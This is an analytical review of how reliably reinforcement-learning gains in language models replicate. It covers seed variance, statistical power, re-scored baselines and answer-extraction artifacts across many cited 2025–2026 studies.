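Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, tested whether GRPO could improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen web agent that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They trained it 18 times with different settings and scored each result on 55 episodes (11 tasks from the MiniWoB benchmark, with five starting states each). In each task, the agent has to click, type or select something on a small web page. The supervised model succeeded in 49.1% of episodes and the best GRPO models in 52.7%, a difference of two episodes.

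On a larger set of 275 episodes, one GRPO model beat the supervised model by 5.1 points, with a baseline of 44.7%. A test that treated the episodes as independent gave a p-value of 0.001. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead, the lower end of the interval for the gain reached zero. They then trained the same configuration with six seeds. The six models scored between 45.5% and 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Their average was 49.7%, compared with 49.1% for the supervised model. Gan and colleagues concluded that the original gain came from a lucky training seed.

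That conclusion is probably right, but the two results come from different tests. The 5.1-point gain came from 275 episodes, while the six-seed average came from the original 55, where each episode is worth 1.8 points. On those 55 episodes, the first model gained only 3.6 points. A 95% interval for the six-run average, using a t-distribution to allow for the small number of runs, is about 47.1% to 52.3%. This rules out a typical gain of 5 points on these episodes, but not one of 3. Scoring all six models on the 275 episodes would have been a better test.

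Sahu and Pandey overturned one of their own conclusions. On a copy of the job site Indeed, their agent, a 35-billion-parameter model called Holo3, kept wrongly treating the filter for remote jobs as already on, so it never clicked it. They tried to correct this with an update that combined GRPO with imitation of the action a second model recommended. In an early draft, they reported that the trained agent clicked the filter on none of 14 occasions and concluded that training could not correct this kind of mistake.

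Five runs of the same update then gave rates of correct clicks of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, compared with 0.05 for the untrained agent. The earlier result was one draw from a very wide distribution. Each rate is the share of 21 recorded screens, pooled from six attempts at the task, on which the agent clicked correctly. It does not measure how many tasks the agent completed. In tests of complete tasks on three other sites, similar corrections helped on one and made no difference on two.

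A second result from the same project also failed to repeat. With one run at each training set size, the success rate of another correction rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as the set grew from 4 to 16 examples. Averaged over three repetitions with different examples, the rates were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40 in order of increasing size.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran their seed test only after building several Greek training sets and comparing the results. Their three runs spanned 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every effect of data or training schedule that they had measured with single runs was smaller than this range, so they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one result, a 6.9-point loss of accuracy from a second training phase, because they had estimated it across 15 separately trained models. They calculated that an ordinary comparison would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect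 a 6.3-point effect with 90% power, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

### Findings that held

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems and varied how strict the reward's tests were. A lenient reward checked programs only on small inputs, so a correct but slow program could pass. A strict reward used every test. They trained with three seeds at each of three levels of strictness, for both 7- and 32-billion-parameter models.

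After 6,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter models scored 61.7% on LiveCodeBench with a lenient reward and 61.6% with the strictest. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.5 and 0.2 points, respectively, compared with about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter models. These standard deviations include evaluation noise because Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem, so the variance from training alone may be smaller.

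The main finding, that strict training changed how programs failed, held across seeds. On hard problems, 17.3% of the larger model's programs exceeded the time or memory limit after lenient training and 8.7% did after strict training, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 points. The 8.6-point difference is more than nine times its standard error. The share of programs with wrong answers or crashes rose from 37.5% under the lenient reward to 49.0% under the strict one. The standard deviation of the strict figure was 3.3 points, so this difference is about six standard errors.

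Few teams could repeat such runs 16 times. Each 32-billion-parameter run in this setting used 256 H100 GPUs for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Sixteen runs for each of two recipes would take about 360,000 GPU-hours.

Smaller gains can also survive replication if the scores are steady enough. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, a variant that more strongly reinforces correct answers the model rarely produces. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled models with each method, using the same three seeds, and averaged the avg@32 scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

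| Model | GRPO, average ± standard deviation | VEPO, average ± standard deviation | Gain for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.4 ± 0.46 | 50.6 ± 0.60 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 58.9 ± 0.44 | 61.1 ± 0.40 | 2.3, 2.4, 1.9 |

In an unpaired comparison, the gains are about 5 and 6.4 standard errors. Pairing the runs by seed makes the result look much stronger, because the gains range over only 0.3 and 0.5 points across seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the gain is 0.17 points, whereas independent runs would give about 0.76. The two methods' scores must therefore have moved together almost perfectly across seeds.

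It is hard to say why two runs with the same seed would be so closely linked. They can share the order of the questions, but their rollouts differ once the first updates have made the models different. With only three pairs, the close agreement may be luck, so the unpaired calculation is safer. It still supports a gain on these benchmarks. Fu and colleagues describe the three seeds as evidence of repeatability and avoid strong claims of statistical significance.

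They also used the same seeds to test a simpler variant that encourages all correct answers equally. VEPO beat it by 1.2 to 1.5 points at the smaller size and 1.1 to 1.3 at the larger. The extra weight on rare correct answers therefore seems to account for more than half of VEPO's gain over GRPO.

Repeated training does not rule out some other explanations for a gain. All the runs were tested on the same questions, which could favour one method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the published main results show a gain of 5.9 points on AMC'23 but only 0.1 on AIME'25. Fu and colleagues also tuned the strength of VEPO's added term on a validation set, whereas plain GRPO has no such term.

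Gan and colleagues also found a gain that mostly persisted across repeated training runs. They picked ten MiniWoB tasks on which the supervised agent succeeded more often with random sampling than with greedy decoding. They then trained it on those tasks with two seeds at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each update to the model's weights. Five of the six runs beat the supervised model's 20%. The best reached 42%, but choosing the best of several runs inflates a result. The average over all six was 33%, still 13 points above the supervised model.

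### Why estimates of training variance differ

The standard deviations in these studies range from less than 1 point to 35.

| Study | Training | What the score measures | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and Pandey | GRPO with imitation, 35 billion parameters | One corrective click on 21 screens | 5 | 35 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning, 35 billion | 1,000 Greek questions | 3 | 4.4 points |
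| Gan and colleagues | GRPO, 4 billion | 55 web episodes | 6 | 2.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | GRPO variant, 7 billion | LiveCodeBench | 3 | 0.7–1.0 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | GRPO variant, 32 billion | LiveCodeBench | 3 | 0.5 points or less |
| Fu and colleagues | GRPO and VEPO, 1.5 and 7 billion | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 0.4–0.6 points |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. With 55 episodes, a small change in behaviour that turns one failure into a success raises the score by 1.8 points. Such a change barely moves an average over six benchmarks with 32 answers per question.

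The spread between runs also depends on the measure, so a low $s$ for one measure does not guarantee a low $s$ for another. The weakest of the three Greek models failed to write its answer on the requested final line for 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two, so much of its lower score may reflect formatting rather than reasoning. All three models reasoned in Greek equally consistently, and their median reasoning length varied only between 132 and 152 words. In the programming study, the strictly trained 32-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on overall accuracy but 3.3 points on the rate of wrong or crashing programs among hard problems.

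Larger models were steadier in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the only ones here that compare two sizes under nearly the same recipe and find a clear difference. But size alone does not make training stable. Sahu and Pandey also trained Fara-7B, a smaller agent, to make a similar corrective click. It did so at a rate of 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.14 over three runs, and was steadier than the 35-billion-parameter agent. That test is weak evidence about size because it used only seven screens and a purely supervised update.

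A high learning rate can amplify early differences between runs. In Gan and colleagues' ten-task experiment, the two seeds differed by 6 points at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, 8 points at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 24 points at $1 \times 10^{-5}$. At the highest rate, one run scored 6 points below the supervised model and the other scored 18 points above it. Two runs per setting give only a rough picture, but Zheng and colleagues' programming study is consistent with it. That study used a learning rate of $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, about 20 times lower than the lowest rate in the ten-task experiment.

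Sparse rewards make training depend on a few lucky rollouts. The untrained Holo3 agent produced the right click on Indeed in 1.4% of samples. In ordinary GRPO with groups of eight, about 89% of groups would contain no such click and so teach the model nothing. A run that finds several correct clicks early can reinforce them and then find more. If the model never produces the action, the variance between runs disappears because no run learns anything. Sahu and Pandey saw this with an action that ends a finished task. The reward part of their update, used alone, produced a success rate of zero in all three runs, whereas imitation alone produced 1.00 in all three.

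Studies also differ in what they count as "another run". Sahu and Pandey separated several sources of variation by collecting three independent sets of training data for each correction and training with eight seeds on each set. For the Indeed click, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was residual variation between runs, which they attribute to nondeterminism, though this residual would also include any interaction between data and seed. Scoring the same checkpoint again added almost no variance.

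For two easier corrections, the choice of data accounted for only about 16 to 22% of the variation. All these shares are imprecise because they come from only three sets of data. They still suggest a study that changes only the seed, not the data, can miss much of the variation another team would encounter.

### What three runs can support

Three runs per recipe are enough to confirm a difference that is large compared with $s$. A t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 3.1$s$, which is about 3 points when $s$ is 1 and more than 15 when $s$ is 5. The shift in failure types under strict rewards was well above this threshold, and so was VEPO's 2.2-point gain, because its standard deviation was only about half a point. A 2-point gain on a test with an $s$ of 2.5 would be far below it.

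If all three runs of a new method beat their paired baselines, that alone is weak evidence that the method is better. When two methods are equally good, one or the other wins all three comparisons a quarter of the time. The case for the new method therefore depends on how large the gains are relative to their spread.

Three runs also can't measure $s$ accurately. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate it at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. A team can get a more accurate estimate by pooling runs from several recipes that seem to have the same variance. The three 7-billion-parameter recipes in the programming study had standard deviations of roughly 0.85 points, and pooling their nine runs gives an interval of about 0.5 to 1.9.

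Occasional failures are easy to miss in a small number of runs. If a recipe fails in 30% of runs, three runs will all succeed 34% of the time, and if it fails in 10%, they will all succeed 73% of the time. In ten runs of the Indeed correction, Sahu and Pandey found two clusters, with about 40% of runs near a rate of 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, so the average of 0.53 is not close to either cluster. They treat the distribution as two-peaked, although the p-value of their main test was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five runs it had been 0.38.

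A single run can support claims about quantities that barely depend on the training seed. Verma accepts one run for measuring processing speed if the measurement covers many batches, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. When a result fails to repeat, Verma advises checking whether a software library has changed before attributing the difference to the seed. This advice followed a case in which an update had altered the results.

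Researchers sometimes save compute by estimating $s$ from the variation between checkpoints of one run. Verma rules this out. Successive checkpoints share the same data order and almost the same weights, so an early problem in a run can affect all its later checkpoints. Their scores can then be close together but far from those of another run, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because checkpoints differ when the model is improving or deteriorating. One of Gan and colleagues' runs scored 50.9% after the first round of training and later fell to between 35% and 40%. That fall is weak evidence of where a second run would have ended.

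Averaging neighbouring checkpoints, as Wang did on SWE-bench Verified, makes the comparison of two particular runs more precise, but it does not show whether another pair of runs from the same two recipes would rank in the same order.

Reusing data can hide variation in a similar way. For the Indeed click, Sahu and Pandey first varied the training data by taking different subsets of one batch and found a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.36 when they used separately collected batches. Three of the ten runs on new batches had a success rate below 0.10, but none of the 24 runs on subsets did.

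## Re-scoring published models and their baselines

Repeating the scoring or training reduces the effect of luck, but it cannot fix a comparison in which the two models were tested under different conditions. Two reanalyses from 2025 checked published work for such errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested more than 30 released models in one common setup. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting scores in seven papers with scores from other sources. Prabhu worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent.

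### Released models in one setup

The common setup had six benchmarks: AIME'24, AIME'25, AMC'23, MATH-500, Minerva (university-level quantitative problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). Hochlehnert and colleagues used ten evaluation seeds on the AIME and AMC benchmarks and three on the others. All models ran on the same type of GPU, and one program extracted and checked their answers. The researchers tuned temperature and top-p separately for each model, while the chat template and token limit depended on the model family.

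The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for some of the models. Standard deviations between runs were mostly 3 to 6 points on the first three tests and below 2 on the others.

| Model | Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 30.5 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS2 | RL | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 29.2 | 53.7 |
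| STILL-3 | RL | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 30.0 | 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 30.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 31.0 | 55.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 56.2 | 64.3 | 17.3 | 29.0 |
| LIMR | RL | 30.7 | 7.8 | 62.2 | 76.5 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 28.0 | 8.8 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's own | 15.7 | 10.7 | 67.0 | 82.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
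| **Qwen2.5-7B** | starting model | 3.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | 19.7 | 15.7 | 59.5 | 83.9 | 31.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's own | 12.3 | 7.3 | 52.8 | 77.1 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT on the instruct model | 30.5 | 26.0 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 37.9 | 55.6 |

R1-Distill-1.5B is DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, and nine of the re-scored models started from it. On AIME'24 its ten runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and those of Open-RS2 had one of 7.7. The standard error of the difference is

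$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2 + 7.7^2}{10}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

The gain of 2.6 points is therefore 0.9 standard errors, well within the noise. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6. Its gain of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6, which puts it 3.2 standard errors from zero. Chance variation in the sampled answers would rarely produce a gain that large.

Training may still have improved Open-RS2. The 95% interval for its gain runs from about −3 to +9 points, which includes a gain of 5 but excludes the gains of 10 to 15 points that the Open-RS developers reported on AIME and two other tests.

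Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly on the distilled model, but their results support FastCuRL nearly as well. FastCuRL gained 3.7 standard errors on AIME'24 and 2.3 on AIME'25, and it matched or beat DeepScaleR on AMC'23, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The comparison in the paper's opening figure is even stricter, because it sets the trained models' averages against the range of the baseline's single runs. DeepScaleR's average is only 1.7 single-run standard deviations above the baseline, although the difference between the two averages is well beyond what noise would explain.

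A second team re-scored some of the same models. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used one answer checker, one family of prompts and 32 answers per question. The two re-scorings on AIME'24 agree much better with each other than with the published scores:

| Model | Published score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
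|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Measured from a baseline of 28.7%, DeepScaleR's gain is 14.4 points using its published score, but 8.3 and 9.8 points using the re-scorings, or about two thirds of the published gain. Almost none of Open-RS3's gain remains after re-scoring. Its published score of 46.7% equals 14 correct answers out of 30, which is a possible score for a single pass, but a model that averages 30% with a standard deviation of about 5 points would very rarely score that high in one pass. Selecting the best of many checkpoints, or some difference in the test conditions, is a more likely explanation than one lucky run.

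When Tu and colleagues re-scored 14 published results, eight fell and six rose. One NVIDIA model rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on AMC'23. On AIME'24, however, six of seven scores fell, as would be expected if developers chose which checkpoint to release partly by its score on that exam. Tu and colleagues warn that the published scores used different metrics and sampling settings, so part of each difference comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

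### Gains over base models and from supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning produced much clearer gains when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero-7B beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15 points on MATH-500, 17 on Minerva and 15 on OlympiadBench, where the standard deviations are below 2 points. Sampling noise is too small to explain these gains, but test conditions may explain part of them. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reports that the official chat template lowers the scores of Qwen base models.

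Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, also beat Alibaba's instruct version of that model. It led by 7 to 9 points on four of the tests and more than doubled the instruct model's score on AIME'25. The instruct model was ahead by 3.3 points on Minerva, although Hochlehnert and colleagues describe Open Reasoner Zero's lead as holding on all benchmarks.

They also conclude that instruction tuning still works better than the reinforcement learning methods. The evidence is mixed for the larger Qwen2.5-Math model. Its instruct version beat Oat-Zero-7B on four tests, by at most 3.5 points, but trailed it by 12.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. Alibaba also used reinforcement learning in the last stage of training its Qwen2.5-Math instruct models, so their scores are not evidence of what can be achieved without it.

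Supervised fine-tuning gave the most consistent results. OpenThinker-7B beat its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all six tests, by 3 points on Minerva and by 11 to 19 on the others. Its training data consisted of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers has no such teacher. The comparison is useful to someone who wants a good small model, but it does not show that imitation is the better algorithm when both methods have the same information. (One model in the supervised group, Eurus2 Prime, in fact comes from a paper on reinforcement learning.)

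### Whether lower AIME'25 scores prove overfitting

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning scored markedly lower on AIME'25 than on AIME'24, and they interpret this as overfitting. They also describe AIME'25 as the harder exam, which would lower every model's score. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 6.4 points lower on AIME'25 before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it, and OpenR1, a supervised model, scored 12.8 points lower.

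A fairer test compares each model's gain over its own starting model on the two exams, because a harder exam affects both models.

| Model | Training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | RL | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| STILL-3 | RL | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | RL | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | +16.4 | +15.7 |
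| OpenThinker-7B | SFT | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B disappeared on the newer exam, while those of DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero carried over almost completely. For STILL-3 and FastCuRL, each model's gains on the two exams differ by only about one standard error. The loss of gains is therefore specific to particular models, chiefly two trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and not general to reinforcement learning.

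A harder exam can also shrink a gain, because a model that solves few questions may improve by fewer points. A rough calculation suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain LIMR's result on AIME'25. LIMR's rise from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME'24 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. The same factor on AIME'25 would raise the starting model's 8.7% to 13.9%, but LIMR scored 7.8%, with a standard error of about 1 point.

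Possible reasons include overfitting during reinforcement learning and selecting checkpoints by their AIME'24 score. The questions may also have been in the base model's pretraining data, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math several months after the 2024 exam. Training could then have made the model better at recalling the answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) corrected for difficulty by comparing models with the distribution of human scores in each year. Many models still scored 10 to 20% too high on AIME'24. This suggests contamination, but the high scores were not confined to models like LIMR, so they aren't evidence of a problem specific to those models' training method. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the mix of topics may also have favoured the trained models in one year.

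### Starting scores that were too low

Without running any models, Chandak and colleagues compared the accuracy that each of seven papers reported for its model before training with Alibaba's official figure or the result from the common setup described above. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the reference. In several, the trained model also scored below it, so better test settings alone would have raised the reported score more than the training did.

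They attribute the lost points to the prompt template, answer parsing, temperature, token limit and the lack of solved examples in the prompt. A base model follows a format more reliably when given a few such examples (few-shot prompting).

The trained model often avoids these penalties because it was trained under the same conditions. During training, an answer that is cut off or impossible to parse earns no reward, so the model learns to finish before the cutoff and put its answer in the right place.

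The essay's diagnoses of individual papers, summarised in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, are partly guesses based on the settings each paper disclosed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* scored a base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in a format the model followed badly. With a boxed answer, the untrained model did better than the trained one. *VeriFree* used temperature 0, against the advice in Qwen3's documentation, and a paper on entropy minimisation used a very low temperature. The summary gives no specific fault for *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, only a starting score below those found elsewhere.

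Reinforcement learning on a single training problem produced one of the largest claimed gains, raising Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. In the common setup, the untrained model scored 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. However, this new baseline had a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three seeds. Sampling alone cannot produce a standard deviation above about 2.2 points on 500 questions, so something other than the sampled answers must have differed between those runs.

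The official Qwen scores come from few-shot prompts, but some of the papers tested their trained models without examples. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

An erroneously low score for the untrained model also weakens some claims less than others. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, one of the seven papers, trains a model to prefer answers it is confident in. Its 2026 conference version still claims to match GRPO on mathematics. That claim compares two trained models, so if both were tested under the same conditions, an error in the untrained model's score doesn't affect it. The error does affect the measured improvement from either method.

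### 49% or 64% for the same model

The best-documented dispute is over the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 49.4%, using Alibaba's default system prompt and no further instructions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports 63.6%, and *Absolute Zero* reports 64.8%.

The choice of baseline changes the apparent value of every reward that Shao and colleagues tried:

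| Reward during training | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Coin toss | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, makes the same subtraction with rounded figures and finds that some of the gains almost disappear. But the last column compares trained models scored in one setup with an untrained model scored in another.

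In the online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that a better setup might add 15 points to every model, before and after training, in which case the original gains would stand. Settling this would require scoring both sets of weights in the same way. The essay's authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released. They asked researchers to publish the model's answer to each question in future. They added that their main point was that if changing the test settings raises accuracy as much as training does, the training may not have improved reasoning. The commenter concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false, and the authors accepted that reading.

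The commenter had also pointed out that Alibaba's own paper reports only 55.4% for the base model, with four solved examples in the prompt. The authors replied that this figure is for the full MATH test, not MATH-500. That explains little of the gap if the 500 problems are a representative sample, because the model's score on a sample of that size should be within about 4 points of its score on the full test. The rest must come from test conditions, so neither 49% nor 64% is simply the model's true accuracy.

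Results from the common setup give some indication of how much a better test could have raised the trained models' scores. In that setup, three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. That is 12 to 15 points above the base model and close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues measured in their own setup. If a better test had added another 15 points, their model would have scored 93%, far above the 82.9% of Alibaba's instruct model. The gain from correct rewards is therefore probably nearer 15 points than 29. The model rewarded by coin toss scored 70.8% and had more room to rise, so its gain could be well above 6.5 points.

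The Spurious Rewards team responded to the criticism in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They accepted that baselines differ between papers because prompts do, and reported that the effects of training held across several prompts. They also found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points and worked better than the prompt from the common setup. This weakens the case for treating 64.3% as the correct baseline. It also supports the essay's main argument, because a nonsense prompt with no training brought the model to about 69%, within 2 points of its score after training on coin tosses. The follow-up links to released models, which makes the comparison the commenter wanted possible. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the original gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points in its abstract.

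### Scoring both models in the same way

Several studies from 2026 score a starting model and its trained successor under identical conditions. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) stored answers from both models and ran different answer-extraction programs on them. Because the answers stay fixed, any change in a model's score from one program to another is due to the program.

One science question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends its answer by naming option B in ordinary text, while a version trained by reinforcement learning puts B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a program that reads only boxes gives credit to the trained model alone. With such a program, the measured gain on 500 questions of this kind was 30.6 points. It fell to 9.8 points with an extractor Lyu wrote to accept a stated answer in either form, and to 1.0 with a third program that searches the text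 more widely.

Re-scoring with a new answer extractor reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0 across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. About 82% of the original gain came from where the model wrote its answer. To check whether this result depended on the extractor, Lyu also had language models read a sample of the answers, with the source model and the correct answer withheld. Those readings put the share at 77%.

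These figures cover only comparisons with a clearly positive gain, and all four trained models come from one family of releases. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, the share was about 2%, because the base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, there was almost no such effect with box-reading programs, since 96 to 97% of the readable answers from both models contained a box. Missing boxes are therefore unlikely to explain much of the mathematics gains when models are asked to box their answers, though unfinished answers remain a possible cause.

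*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured the effect of such unfinished answers on released pairs of reasoning models. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change after training came from finishing within the limit, so a short limit can exaggerate the gain from training. When both models had enough room to finish, the trained model was still better, mainly because it more reliably solved problems that the starting model could sometimes solve.

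Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, briefly trained every model before testing it, first on a single example and then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding the answer that the model gave most often. On reasoning tasks, the gap between the starting models and their trained successors largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the original gain came from familiarity with the task. The result shows that brief training without correct answers can produce a similar improvement. It does not show that the earlier training had no effect, because the brief training is itself reinforcement learning and changes the weights.

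### One checkpoint and the method behind it

These re-scorings test weights that a team chose to release, so their margins of error leave out training variance. If true ability had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs of DeepScaleR's recipe, the standard error of its AIME'24 gain would rise from 2.6 points to 3.3, and the gain would be 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.2. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain would be 1.5 standard errors.

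It is equally hard to generalise from a poor result. Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR were both trained with reinforcement learning from the same distilled model, but with different data, settings and amounts of computation, so the difference in their scores can't be credited to any one of these. Careful re-scoring also can't correct for a bug that weakened a competing model during training. To find out which method is better, researchers have to train the competitors again under the same conditions.

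## Retraining competing methods in one corrected setup

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrained competing methods for selecting and weighting the rollouts GRPO learns from, using one recipe for all of them. Other retraining studies found faults in shared software that had weakened one side of several published comparisons.

### Eight ways of choosing what to learn from

Liang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on 15,000 problems in mathematics, logic and science, with five rollouts per problem. They ran 13 configurations with the same 12 seeds and scored every model on 12 benchmarks. Plain GRPO, which weights all rollouts equally, raised average accuracy from 42.0% to 49.8%, a gain of 7.76 points (95% interval 7.28 to 8.25). The same recipe raised Llama-3.1-8B from 10.9% to 21.1%, a gain of 10.25 points (7.75 to 12.33). Both are base models,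 so part of each gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

Four of the methods discard some rollouts, and four change the rollouts' weights. The table compares each method with plain GRPO on Qwen, pairing runs by seed.

| Method | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only groups with two or three correct answers out of five | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
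| Keep the three answers per group with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Keep the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Give improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Weight answers by the square root of the advantage's size | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| Weight answers by the exponential of the advantage's size | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
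| Double the weight of answers with mid-range rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |

All eight intervals include zero, so the experiment found no clear gain or loss from any method. But this does not prove that the methods are equal to plain GRPO, because each interval also includes nonzero differences. To show equivalence, a team would choose a margin that it considers negligible and check that the whole interval lies inside it. Only the methods in the first and last rows pass with a margin of 1 point, and none pass with a margin of half a point.

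The experiment's precision also varied by method. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1 point for the method in the first row, but of about 3.4 points for the square-root weighting, whose results varied much more between seeds. The evidence against large gains is stronger, since seven of the eight intervals exclude a gain of 1 point or more. Liang and colleagues do not claim equivalence, and they note that longer training or other settings might produce gains.

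They also tested three methods that change the proportions of mathematics, logic and science during training. These scored 0.16 to 0.61 points above a control with fixed, equal proportions, and again every interval included zero. That control averaged 49.00%, while plain GRPO, which also draws equally from the three subjects, averaged 49.77%. The 0.77-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors and is larger than any of the gains under study. It came from either luck or some difference between the two sets of runs. All three methods scored below plain GRPO.

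Which method ranks best can also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once on all 12 benchmarks and once on only six, five of them in mathematics. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33.

In an early round of Llama results, the evaluation program silently gave zero to mathematics tasks it did not support, which produced overall scores of 14 to 16%. Liang and colleagues discarded those scores. If they had compared them with correctly scored runs, the scoring error alone would have created a gap of 5 points or more.

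### GRPO against fine-tuning on the same prompts

Retraining under one recipe can also confirm a large difference. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same checker and the same sets of at most 100 problems. The answer to each problem is a single whole number, such as the count of values left after filtering a range of integers.

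Chaudhry tuned the rival method with a search over 27 training runs, but trained GRPO with one published recipe, almost unchanged. With three seeds per method, GRPO still led by 8.4 points on easy problems, 9.2 on a mixed set and 10.9 on problems that the starting model sometimes solved. GRPO's answers were longer and hit the token limit more often. When Chaudhry counted every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong and every cut-off rival answer as right, GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

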